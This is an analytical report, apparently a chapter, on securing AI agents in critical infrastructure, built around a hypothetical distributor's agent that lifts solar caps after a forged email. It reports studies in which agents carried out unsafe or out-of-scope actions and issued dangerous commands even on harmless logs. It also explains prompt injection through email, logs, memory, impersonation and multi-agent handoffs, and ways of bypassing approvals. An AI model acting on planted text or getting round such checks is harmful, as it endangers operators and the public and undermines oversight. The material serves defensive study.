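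None of these disclosures reports that an attacker reached an infrastructure operator's control systems. The thefts at Drift and Vercel involved business and cloud systems, and the ServiceNow flaw had no known victims. Attackers targeting industrial controllers may not need an agent's identity. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign against Siemens PLCs in the United States, in which unidentified attackers used internet scanning services to find directly exposed controllers. The incidents are therefore evidence that agents' tokens and identities fail in the way described, but only indirect evidence of a danger to the grid.

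### One agent's output as another's evidence

Dividing the work among several agents limits what each can do, but the agents still have to exchange results. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and traces how one agent influences another. Messages carry that influence directly, and shared state, such as a stored plan or summary, preserves it after the exchange ends. Voting or consensus combines it with other agents' outputs, and delegation adds the authority to act.

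One failure they describe is transitive authorization failure, in which instructions or authority pass from agent to agent and lead to an action outside the original purpose or scope. In their main example of an attack, outside content enters the system and trusted agents pass it along to an agent that can write code or send email. Each handoff may look valid to the agent that receives it.

At the distributor, it could go like this:

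1. The email agent reads a forged notice and sends the maintenance agent a message: "Vendor confirms software update complete on nine units."
2. The maintenance agent closes the work order and cites the email agent's message.
3. The SCADA agent finds a closed work order and a matching message from another of the company's agents, and lifts the caps.

By the last step, nothing in the SCADA agent's context shows that the whole story began with an unverified email, so one external source looks like two internal ones. Yang and colleagues discuss this as a loss of independence, which can happen without the agents conspiring, for instance when they use the same model or read the same poisoned document.

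Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. AppOmni mentions earlier research in which ServiceNow agents that could discover one another were tricked into recruiting a more powerful agent for a malicious task.

It is less clear how much of the danger comes from the exchange between agents and how much from each agent's own weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of them compared the group with a single agent. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events, so their rates can't be compared. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the same arrangement of agents may lower the risk in some settings and raise it in others. Researchers have studied recovery less than prevention. Revoking the email agent's credentials, for example, would not reopen the work order or put the caps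 back.

### Logs that show only the agent

Suppose a customer's appliances fail and the distributor investigates. The SCADA log contains nine entries, each recording when the operations agent set a cap to 100%. The entries would be identical whether a dispatcher ordered the change, a forged email prompted it, or a thief used the agent's token. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs to know who assigned the task, what was in the agent's context, and which other agents were involved.

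The Five Eyes agencies warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity appear legitimate in audit logs, which delays detection. Recording more only partly solves this problem, because an agent's full record includes long stretches of reasoning and retrieved text, much of it repetitive. When several agents work together, the record may also be split across different logs.

In the Drift case, Google advised customers to check their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift used, and published the internet addresses and software names it had seen in the attacks. Several of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This kind of check works against a thief who uses a stolen token from another computer, but it would not catch a misled agent, whose requests come from the usual machine and software, perhaps at the usual time of day.

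### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Recommendations from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners address most of these failures. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with keys no other agent shares, and a registry should list approved agents so that services can refuse the rest. Credentials should expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, the agent should obtain a credential only when it needs one and prove its identity again before each privileged call, while a central policy service checks every request as it arrives. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions, and should delegate authority only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

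Several of these measures would have helped in the documented cases. A separate secret for each customer would have confined a leak at ServiceNow to one company, and short-lived tokens might have expired before the Drift thieves used them. But the guidance gives no figures for how much any measure reduces attacks or costs to run. Strong identity also does little about a confused deputy, although it makes the logs reliable evidence of which agent acted. The distributor's agent could still lift nine caps because of a forged email, even with its own key, a fresh credential and an entry in the registry.

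The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. But if the approving agents use the same model and read the same email, their agreement may count for little more than one agent's opinion, a problem Yang and colleagues describe. The distributor would do better to have the second approval depend on something the email's author can't influence, such as a phone call to the vendor.

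The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to ask first whether a task needs an agent at all. They don't define low risk precisely, but they tell organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Lifting an export cap rates poorly on those criteria because, although a dispatcher can lower the cap again in seconds, that won't repair an appliance the voltage has already damaged.

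The advice also requires the task to be non-sensitive, so removing the agent's write access would not satisfy it. Vendors' email and customers' meter readings are sensitive, and the Drift thieves did their damage by reading data. On a strict view, the distributor's agent should not be doing most of its present job. According to the opening of the guidance, agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure, so at least some operators have gone further than the agencies recommend.

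## How hostile content in the context leads to unsafe actions

Adversarial context manipulation means placing false or hostile content where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. For example, an attacker without a login can influence the distributor's agent by getting a forged vendor email into its context.

A forger could attach a file with a hidden instruction telling the agent to set the nine caps to 100%. This would be indirect prompt injection, the best-known form of the attack. The forger could instead give no instruction and falsely report that a software update is complete. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions might still lift the caps after reading that report, because a genuine notice would look the same. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that false reports are harder to stop than hidden instructions.

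### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program around the model marks where the company's instructions end and a tool result begins, using markers that are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions and to treat tool results as information, but nothing in the model enforces this, and the tendency varies with the wording of the text.

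Databases have a better defense against SQL injection than language models have against hostile text, because a program can send a database the command and the user's text separately, and the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate input for text that it should read but not follow as instructions.

Instructions and data are also hard to separate in operations work. As Bilal and colleagues point out, much of the context for an operations task is in work orders, manuals and handover notes. These are full of legitimate instructions, and an agent that ignored all of them would be of little use to the distributor, so the model has to judge from the text which ones to act on.

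Some models issue dangerous commands even without an attacker. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on harmless cloud logs and error reports, some of which listed the repair steps for incidents that staff had already resolved. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9. The other six did so at most twice each.

### Who can write to the agent's context

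Outsiders can reach the distributor's agent by several routes, and the agent reads each at a different moment:

| Content | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and documents | anyone who knows the mailbox address; suppliers of manuals and specification sheets | when a task needs a vendor's notice or technical data |
| Work orders | employees, contractors and other agents | when it checks whether a job is finished |
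| Logs and alarm text | anyone whose input ends up in an error message or a device name | when it investigates a fault, which the attacker may have caused |
| Tool descriptions | whoever maintains the MCP server, or breaks into it | when a session starts, before any task |
| Stored memory | indirectly, anyone whose text the agent has read and saved | days or weeks later, when a task resembles the saved entry |
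| Messages that claim authority | anyone who can reach a channel and imitate a manager, regulator or vendor | at any time, including during an emergency |

Staff rarely read tool descriptions after installation. A supplier can change a description in an update, and the new text enters the context of every session. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the program around the model record a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description. Comparing hashes reveals a change without asking a model to judge the text. This would not help against a description that was hostile from the start.

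### False facts in documents and work orders

Companies have begun to use language models to turn technical documents into structured records, and a false value in a source document can pass into the record. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested this with five models on six tasks, including writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and extracting compliance data from vendors' quotes. Hostile text, placed either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt, succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Text inside the document, which is closer to what a dishonest vendor could arrange, succeeded in 57.0% of trials with that placement.

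The attacker's aim affected the success rate more than the task did. Text meant to make the model disregard its instructions succeeded in 47.7% of trials. Text meant to make it replace a true value with a false one succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, with the highest rate for work orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the false value every time. The most resistant model was a Claude Sonnet, identified as version 4.6 in the paper's list of models but as 5 in its results. Attacks succeeded against it in 10.7% of all trials but in 45% of the falsification trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to refuse a request to correct a fact because it resembles ordinary use.

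The overall rate probably overstates the danger to a company that uses a current model, because three of the five models tested were small open-weight models with attack success rates above 83%. The scoring was also crude, because a program searched each output for telltale strings and might have counted a warning that quoted the false value as a successful attack. The difference between aims is more informative than the average because it appeared in every task.

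For the distributor, a false rating in a specification sheet could end up in a work order. When the agent later reads that order, the rating looks like the company's own record.

### Attacks through logs and alarms

An outsider usually can't edit a company's logs but can often cause an error that the company's software records. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, used this to attack agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Such agents rely on telemetry, the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces about itself. The attack has five steps:

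1. A program explores the target's public website and lists the places that accept input.
2. It sends faulty requests that carry the hostile text in fields such as a username or page address.
3. The website logs the errors, including the text.
4. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
5. The agent searches the logs for a cause and finds a plausible false diagnosis with a repair attached.

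In the experiments, the attacker's repair weakened the system by adding a software source the attacker controlled, installing an old version with known flaws, or loosening a security setting. The team tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and these three repairs five times, for 180 trials. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of them. The rate was 84% with GPT-4.1 and 96% with the older GPT-4o. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in its judgments of the 20 runs they checked by hand.

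The attack depended on the false diagnosis. When the researchers put ten conventional injection texts in the same log fields, none succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. This comparison used the easiest target, with GPT-4o's external safeguards switched off. Evidently, the model had learned to reject text that tries to take over its task, but it acted on the false diagnosis because a diagnosis was useful for finishing that task.

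Shah's LogJack tested more recent models in April 2026. It uses 32 hostile texts in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output, many of them written to look like official repair steps. Each model saw each text five times, which makes 160 trials. The test program intercepted every command, so nothing actually ran. With standing instructions that allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the results were:

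| Model | Issued the injected command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
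| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued an exact copy of the injected command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and none on harmless logs, so the hostile text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on hostile ones. Much of its risk seems to come from a tendency to attempt fixes even without an attack, though an attacker could exploit that tendency.

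Noticing an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the hostile text in 115 of its 160 trials and Opus in 128, but both issued some dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized a suspicious web address and removed it, but issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

Official-looking detail also made hostile text more effective. GPT-4o resisted one blunt override in all five trials but followed a text with an invented procedure number in all five. Shah wrote the hostile texts and used an unvalidated set of search patterns to classify commands as dangerous, so small differences between models mean little. Because the agent could propose any command, the rates are an upper bound for agents with narrower tools.

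Attackers can similarly insert hostile text into the distributor's alarms through the names installers give devices and the text that vendors' equipment sends. Falsified voltage readings are a different problem because they can mislead the agent without containing any suspicious words.

### Hostile text that the agent remembers

Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session in which the agent read the hostile text. For this to work, the agent has to save a false entry, retrieve it during a later task and act on it. If p_write, p_retrieve and p_use are the probabilities of those steps, each given that the previous one succeeded, the chance of a complete attack is:

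p_write × p_retrieve × p_use

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately on six models. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether the assistant saved a false memory about its user. They then gave the assistant a different task in a new session that did not include the document.

False memories meant to change an agent's actions must be saved, retrieved and then acted on. In a system where a separate program decides what to save, the rates for these steps on a related task were 46.5%, 96% and 79% for GPT-5.5, which multiply to about 35%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were 5.5%, 94% and 60%, or about 3%. Sonnet's advantage came mostly from the first step, since both models usually retrieved a false entry once it was in memory and often acted on it.

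The design of the memory also affected how often the false entry was saved. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved the entry in 91.5% of trials, almost twice as often as the separate program did. On unrelated tasks, all six models retrieved false entries of this type only 13% to 18% of the time. That low rate would do little to protect the distributor, because a false note that one vendor's updates need no inspection would stay unused until the agent next reviewed that vendor's solar units, when it could do harm.

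Memory systems also tend to lose track of where a claim came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim when merging entries but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. For example, "The vendor says the update is complete, not yet verified" might become "the update is complete". Labeling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

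Something similar happens within a single long session, when the program around the model summarizes older parts of the context to make room. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. A dispatcher's morning instruction to leave one line alone could be gone by the afternoon. A large tool result can trigger summarization sooner, so an attacker who floods a log with text may remove a safety instruction without contradicting it.

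*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memory moved the answers of ten agents toward the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than entries from the user. Saving less would reduce the exposure, but according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that readily save and retrieve memories do better on long tasks, though doing so also makes them easier to poison.

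### Messages that claim authority

Operators of critical equipment have to respond to people they may not know, such as regulators, on-call managers or vendors' engineers. An attacker can impersonate any of them and keep the conversation going.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hostile content leads agents to unsafe actions in a simulated nuclear control room. The five agents are a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. The attacker has four channels: writing as an outsider, posing as an insider, sending false vendor advisories and draft procedures, and speaking through a compromised auxiliary agent. A session lasts up to ten messages, and after each one the attacker receives a short summary of its effect. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions. The simulator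 determines this from the state of the plant, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against teams running on four models. Teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, those on GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 35B in 11.4% each, and those on Gemma 4 26B in 12.1%. At least one model failed in 50 sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. They conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, and suggest that a panel of different models with veto power might stop attacks that fool any single model.

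The fact that no session defeated all four models is less impressive than it looks. If the models failed independently at the observed rates, at least one would fail in about 55 of the 149 sessions, and all four would fail together in an expected 0.02 sessions. The actual overlap is close to what chance would produce. Each model also faced each recorded session only once, so some of the apparent differences may come from the luck of a single run. A panel of models would still be useful if their failures were independent, but it would also block legitimate actions whenever one member objected, and Lee and colleagues did not test one in operation.

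Recorded attacks may also understate the danger. In a larger experiment with two of the models, the attacking program generated fresh messages for each team. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of about 570 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Haiku had the best result of any model against the recorded attacks, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of sessions differ in other ways. Impersonating someone in authority was the most successful strategy in the larger experiment, with success rates of 37.8% against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku.

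That experiment also tested ten added guardrails, including a check of senders' signatures, a two-person rule for important actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. Together, they lowered the average loss rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%, but the rate for Haiku rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. The safety adviser had a larger effect. With normal plant conditions and all guardrails on, adding it cut GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Haiku's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Haiku version approved many impersonators' requests that the GPT version vetoed.

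With 72 sessions in each configuration, Haiku's increase of 9.8 points could easily be chance, so the evidence that the adviser made Haiku's team less safe is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the adviser protected one team and failed to protect the other, so an operator has to retest a defense after changing the model. The plant was a simplified text simulation and all four models were relatively small, so the loss rates are weak evidence about a real reactor or the strongest models.

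### What model training achieves

Developers now train models to resist indirect prompt injection, and their published results have improved quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

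Attempts are not independent, however. If each attempt had a separate 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10, or 38%, after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some targets withstand almost every attempt while others fail after fairly few. Repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, and an attacker can easily send the distributor ten emails.

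The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by July 2026, prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 from its June system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model. In that test, attackers adapted their text to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario, and the rate against Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November.

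These are large improvements, and a distributor that chooses a current model over one from 2024 removes much of the risk from hidden instructions. But coding and browser tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a control room. They also measure whether planted text takes over the model's task, which is weak evidence of whether the model would believe a well-written notice of a software update. A review of Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes better resistance to indirect injection, but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization, which impersonators depend on, as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

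Comparing suppliers is difficult. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures for repeated attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, The Decoder reported. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, perhaps to keep grid data in-house, can't assume that the model is as well protected as the best commercial ones.

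### What filters and written warnings achieve

Filters can scan text before the model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested three of them on their false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text, so an operator who tested them only on ordinary logs would have seen nothing wrong.

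Shah had similar results with filters from cloud providers. Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 hostile texts in LogJack and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log format. The timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the texts look routine.

Filters can work better when developers build them for one product. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent in late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

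Written warnings are easier to add. The distributor could add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it not to trust outside text, or wrap that text in markers that label it as untrusted. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both against memory poisoning. An optimized warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when attackers who knew the warning rewrote their text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved nothing false in either case. Labels helped some models greatly, but GPT-5.4 still saved false entries in 69.6% of trials when the text was labeled.

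Telling an agent not to act has similar limits. In LogJack, most models never or almost never issued the injected command when told to report their findings without executing any fix, but Llama 3.3 70B still did so in 30.0% of trials. The agent still had the tools to execute commands, and removing them would have made the instruction unnecessary.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a sanitizer called AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends faulty requests containing a unique marker to the company's own system, records which log fields the marker reaches, and prepares a template for each type of log entry. During operation, it replaces whatever appears in those fields with a neutral label, such as a numbered user, without trying to recognize attacks. The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors, but not what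 the user typed.

None of the earlier attacks succeeded against agents with this sanitizer. It also had little effect on performance. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times without an attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the sanitizer and 18 of 36 without it.

The result is encouraging, but the team repeated its original attacks instead of designing new ones to get around the sanitizer. An attacker could look for a field that the preparation missed, or attack another way, such as through a hostile tool. Some logs may also be too irregular for templates.

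The distributor could replace installers' device names with asset numbers in the same way. It couldn't do this to a vendor's notice, because the agent needs the notice's wording. Email therefore needs other measures, such as separating the component that reads it from the one that acts.

Memory is harder to sanitize when a hostile entry looks like a useful fact, because a sanitizer then has little basis for removing it. In *MemPoison*, one sanitization defense reduced the rate of corrupted answers to 27% overall and to 37% for the most difficult attacks.

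### What human confirmation achieves

The distributor could require a dispatcher to approve every change to an export cap. This stops an attack only if the dispatcher keeps reading the requests and the request contains something that reveals the problem. The engineer in the WinCC demonstration had stopped reading the requests.

A misled agent can make a bad request more convincing. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to the attacker's false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in the explanation. A reviewer who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the explanation.

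Warnings from the model can help reviewers, but they can also leak the information they flag. In one trial by Watson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet noticed an out-of-place confidential reference number in a vendor's document and recommended a review, but its warning repeated the number.

Attackers can also target the approval step. In one group of NRT-Bench sessions, attackers tried to bypass the approvals required for high-impact actions. In the larger experiment, 37.5% of these sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in the loss of a safety function. The approver was a simple rule-based program, and none of these experiments used real operators, so the figures don't show how a trained operator would respond.

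Shah recommends sorting actions by risk. The agent could read without approval but would need a person's approval to make changes, and the system would block commands that alter permissions or run arbitrary programs. The dispatcher would then receive fewer requests and could spend more time on each.

If the dispatcher sees only the agent's summary, she is reading text that the forged email has influenced. A better screen would show the sender's address, the original notice and the name of the person who closed the work order, all taken directly from the subsystems. She can also refuse without much harm when something looks odd, since the nine solar units would stay at 20% of capacity until somebody had checked.

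## Dividing the network into zones with controlled links

Models, filters and dispatchers all miss some attacks, so the distributor also has to limit what a hijacked agent can reach. Industrial operators have long done this by segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them.

How much segmentation helps depends on what the attacker has compromised. An attacker who misleads the model can act only through the agent's tools, while one who breaks into the computer running the agent can install other software and try every connection the network allows from there. Firewalls and similar barriers are built to contain this kind of break-in. They stop a misled model only if they block its tools from reaching a subsystem, because firewall rules don't track whether an email influenced a later command.

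### The Purdue levels

Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed the Purdue model around 1990 to describe how a factory's computers fit together. Security engineers later used its levels to decide where to put barriers. CISA's joint guidance on AI in OT gives examples of AI at each level, and the distributor's systems fit in roughly like this:

| Level | At the distributor | Typical use of AI |
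|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | breakers, voltage sensors, solar units | none on the device itself; its data trains models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs at substations and solar sites | small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA server, operators' screens | models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | the historian, a database of past measurements | maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
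| 4 and 5: business networks | email, work orders, customer and metering records | language models and agents that support business processes |

In a network that follows the model, each level exchanges data mainly with its neighbors, so an attacker who starts in the office has to cross several boundaries to reach a breaker. Some connections skip levels, however. Many solar units report to their manufacturer's cloud service over the customer's own internet connection. A manufacturer that can update the units over that connection may be able to change their output without going through the distributor's network. CISA advises operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site without a constant internet connection.

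### Zones and conduits

Two systems at the same level can need very different protection. A PLC that controls a hospital's supply and one that runs the heating at a depot are both at level 1. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, therefore groups assets with the same security needs into zones and links the zones through controlled channels called conduits.

The operator draws the zones, works out what an attack on each could cause, and sets a target security level for each from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The operator then chooses controls for every zone and conduit. The standard calls for separating business systems from control systems, and control systems from safety systems, which shut equipment down when it becomes dangerous. The distributor might put its control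 room in one zone, each substation in another, and its office systems in a third. The conduit from the office to the control room could carry only the status of work orders.

The distributor's agent doesn't fit into any of these zones because it reads email from strangers, which belongs in the office, and sets export caps, which belongs in the control room. Wherever the company puts it, some conduit has to carry either untrusted text inward or commands across a boundary.

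### What each barrier stops

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, covers the equipment that enforces these boundaries. Zero trust means trusting no user or device just because of where it is on the network, and assuming that an intruder is already inside.

A firewall between two zones blocks unlisted connections but lets through whatever a listed one carries, and one careless rule can undo the separation.

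A buffer network, or demilitarized zone (DMZ), sits between IT and OT. Servers on either side may contact machines in the buffer network, but no connection runs straight through it. For example, the SCADA server might send readings to a copy of the historian there for office staff to read. This keeps an intruder on an office computer from contacting the SCADA server directly. However, an intruder who takes over a machine in the buffer network can use that machine's permitted connections to both sides.

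Remote users enter through a jump host in the buffer network. CISA strongly recommends jump hosts because they add a login to old networks that have none. It also wants them to require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. An agent has no phone, and a company that exempts it from the second factor also exempts anyone who steals the agent's credentials.

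A one-way gateway, or data diode, goes further by using hardware that carries data in only one direction. The OT side has a transmitter, often a light source on an optical fiber, and the office side has only a receiver. Ordinary network protocols rely on a reply to confirm delivery, so a program on the OT side supplies the confirmation itself and sends the data across. A second program rebuilds the data on the office side. If any data is lost on the way, the receiver can't request it again.

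A data diode blocks every inbound command on its link, regardless of the attacker's skill. It still lets sensitive data and false readings out, and it does not stop attacks through USB sticks, which CISA calls a significant route into isolated systems.

IT and OT need separate logins as well as separate networks. CISA advises against any direct trust between their identity systems, because an intruder who steals an office password that also works in the control room can pass through the firewall as an authorized user. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. Compromised credentials shared by IT and OT played a part in 31% of the incidents, the same share as ransomware. Attackers also target the barriers between networks, and an exploited firewall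 or other device at the network's edge played a part in 24% of the incidents.

### Three places to put the agent

Suppose the agent has the full set of tools counted earlier, with 12 untrusted inputs and eight write tools across the four subsystems. The distributor could run it inside the OT network, in the buffer network, or on the office side with a one-way copy of OT data.

| Placement | What a misled model could do | What an intruder on the agent's computer could also try | What work is lost |
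|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the OT network | use all eight write tools, including the one that sets caps | anything in the same zone, possibly including PLCs that obey any well-formed command | little, provided that email and work orders still get in |
| Buffer network | use all eight write tools | the SCADA server's permitted interface, the office servers that the agent uses, and other machines in the buffer network | little |
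| Office side, with a one-way copy | use six write tools, none in SCADA, and give dispatchers bad advice | other office systems, and the copied OT data | setting caps, acknowledging alarms, requesting a fresh reading from SCADA |

Placing the agent inside the OT network brings the least trusted content into the most sensitive zone. If the software that opens PDF attachments has a security flaw, a hostile file could give an attacker control of a computer next to the PLCs. The company could keep email out, but then the agent couldn't read the vendor notices it needs to review the caps.

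In the buffer network, a firewall can limit the agent's computer to one interface on the SCADA server, so an intruder would also have to take over that server to command a breaker. The company should also separate the agent from the other machines in the buffer network, which may include the jump host and the server that distributes software updates. These measures don't help if the model is misled, because all 96 pairs of input and write tool remain open, just as they are when the agent is inside the OT network.

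Placing the agent on the office side removes the 24 pairs that end in a SCADA write tool and leaves 72. However, if SCADA polls a site every 60 seconds and the gateway copies the results every 60 seconds, the agent's readings can be about two minutes old. That is recent enough for deciding whether a vendor's update is complete, but poor for following voltage as clouds pass. A dispatcher also has to enter each change, which takes two hours a day at 40 recommended changes and three minutes each.

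The dispatcher has to spend some of those three minutes checking the agent's recommendation. If the dispatcher types in whatever the agent recommends, the email can still affect the cap despite the one-way gateway.

The agent's placement also affects how easily the company can detect an attack. CISA points out that OT traffic changes little from day to day, and that commands from outside may be a sign of poor segmentation. If the agent is on the office side, any command from the office is suspicious. If the agent is in the buffer network, commands from its computer arrive every morning, so a malicious one attracts less attention.

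The office side looks like the best place for this distributor's agent. Raising a cap is rarely urgent, and customers lose a few hours of exports if it is delayed. Lowering caps when the voltage climbs is more urgent, but conventional automation can do that from voltage readings alone, without an agent that reads email. An operator whose agent has to react within seconds to information from several subsystems would lose much more by moving it out of the control network.

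### The link to a cloud-hosted model

Many agents use a model that runs on a provider's computers. At every step, the agent's program sends the context to the provider and receives text that it may turn into a command. This link should therefore be treated as a separate conduit, with its own rules for each direction.

Outbound traffic may carry voltage readings, vendors' emails and customers' details out of the company. CISA advises operators to keep sensitive data away from externally hosted models, especially engineering data such as network diagrams and asset inventories, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Even short-lived measurements can last longer than expected if a provider trains a model on them. CISA also recommends logging which systems send data to AI services and how much they send. A firewall rule that permits only the provider's address is a weak control by itself,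 because an intruder on the agent's computer could send data to their own account with the same provider.

The inbound traffic is more dangerous because an attacker who could alter the model's replies, for example by breaking into a service that relays them, could issue tool calls without fooling the model. Encryption protects the replies in transit, but not if the attacker controls the computer where they originate.

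A cloud-hosted model can't serve an agent behind a data diode, because the diode would let the request out but block the answer. A distributor that wants its agent inside the OT network must either keep a permanent two-way link between its control systems and the internet or run a model on its own hardware, and that model may resist hostile text less well than the best commercial ones. In the buffer network, a relay can connect to the provider so that no control system has to. On the office side, the link still exposes copied data but doesn't lead to any control system.

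The link can also fail. CISA wants a failsafe that returns any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. The distributor has to decide in advance what happens if the replies stop after the agent has changed five of nine caps. The other four would stay at 20%, which is harmless, but an agent that stopped halfway through a switching sequence could leave a street without power.

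### Official guidance and binding rules

CISA's AI guidance favors designs that push data out of OT. Where data has to reach business networks, it recommends one-way transfer and staging areas with an audit trail. The zero trust guide also favors outbound flows in general, and recommends that each zone be able to run without outside help. It also describes microsegmentation, which can include read and write permissions for single data points in a PLC. Such permissions could let the agent's account change a solar cap on a controller but not a breaker.

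The AI guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change control settings, the guidance suggests requiring a person to step in when a safety threshold is reached, sensor readings conflict or the state of the plant changes. The distributor might, for instance, require a dispatcher's approval before the agent raises more than three caps on one line. An agent in the buffer network could therefore still be consistent with the guidance, although one-way transfer clearly fits it better.

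The AI guidance is voluntary, but some binding rules require network perimeters. The best known are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. CIP-005 requires utilities to place networked control systems with a medium or high impact on the grid inside a defined electronic perimeter and to route outside connections through identified access points. Utilities must also record a reason for each kind of traffic they permit and block the rest. Remote users must go through an intermediate system with multifactor authentication. CIP-003 requires simpler access controls for low-impact systems.

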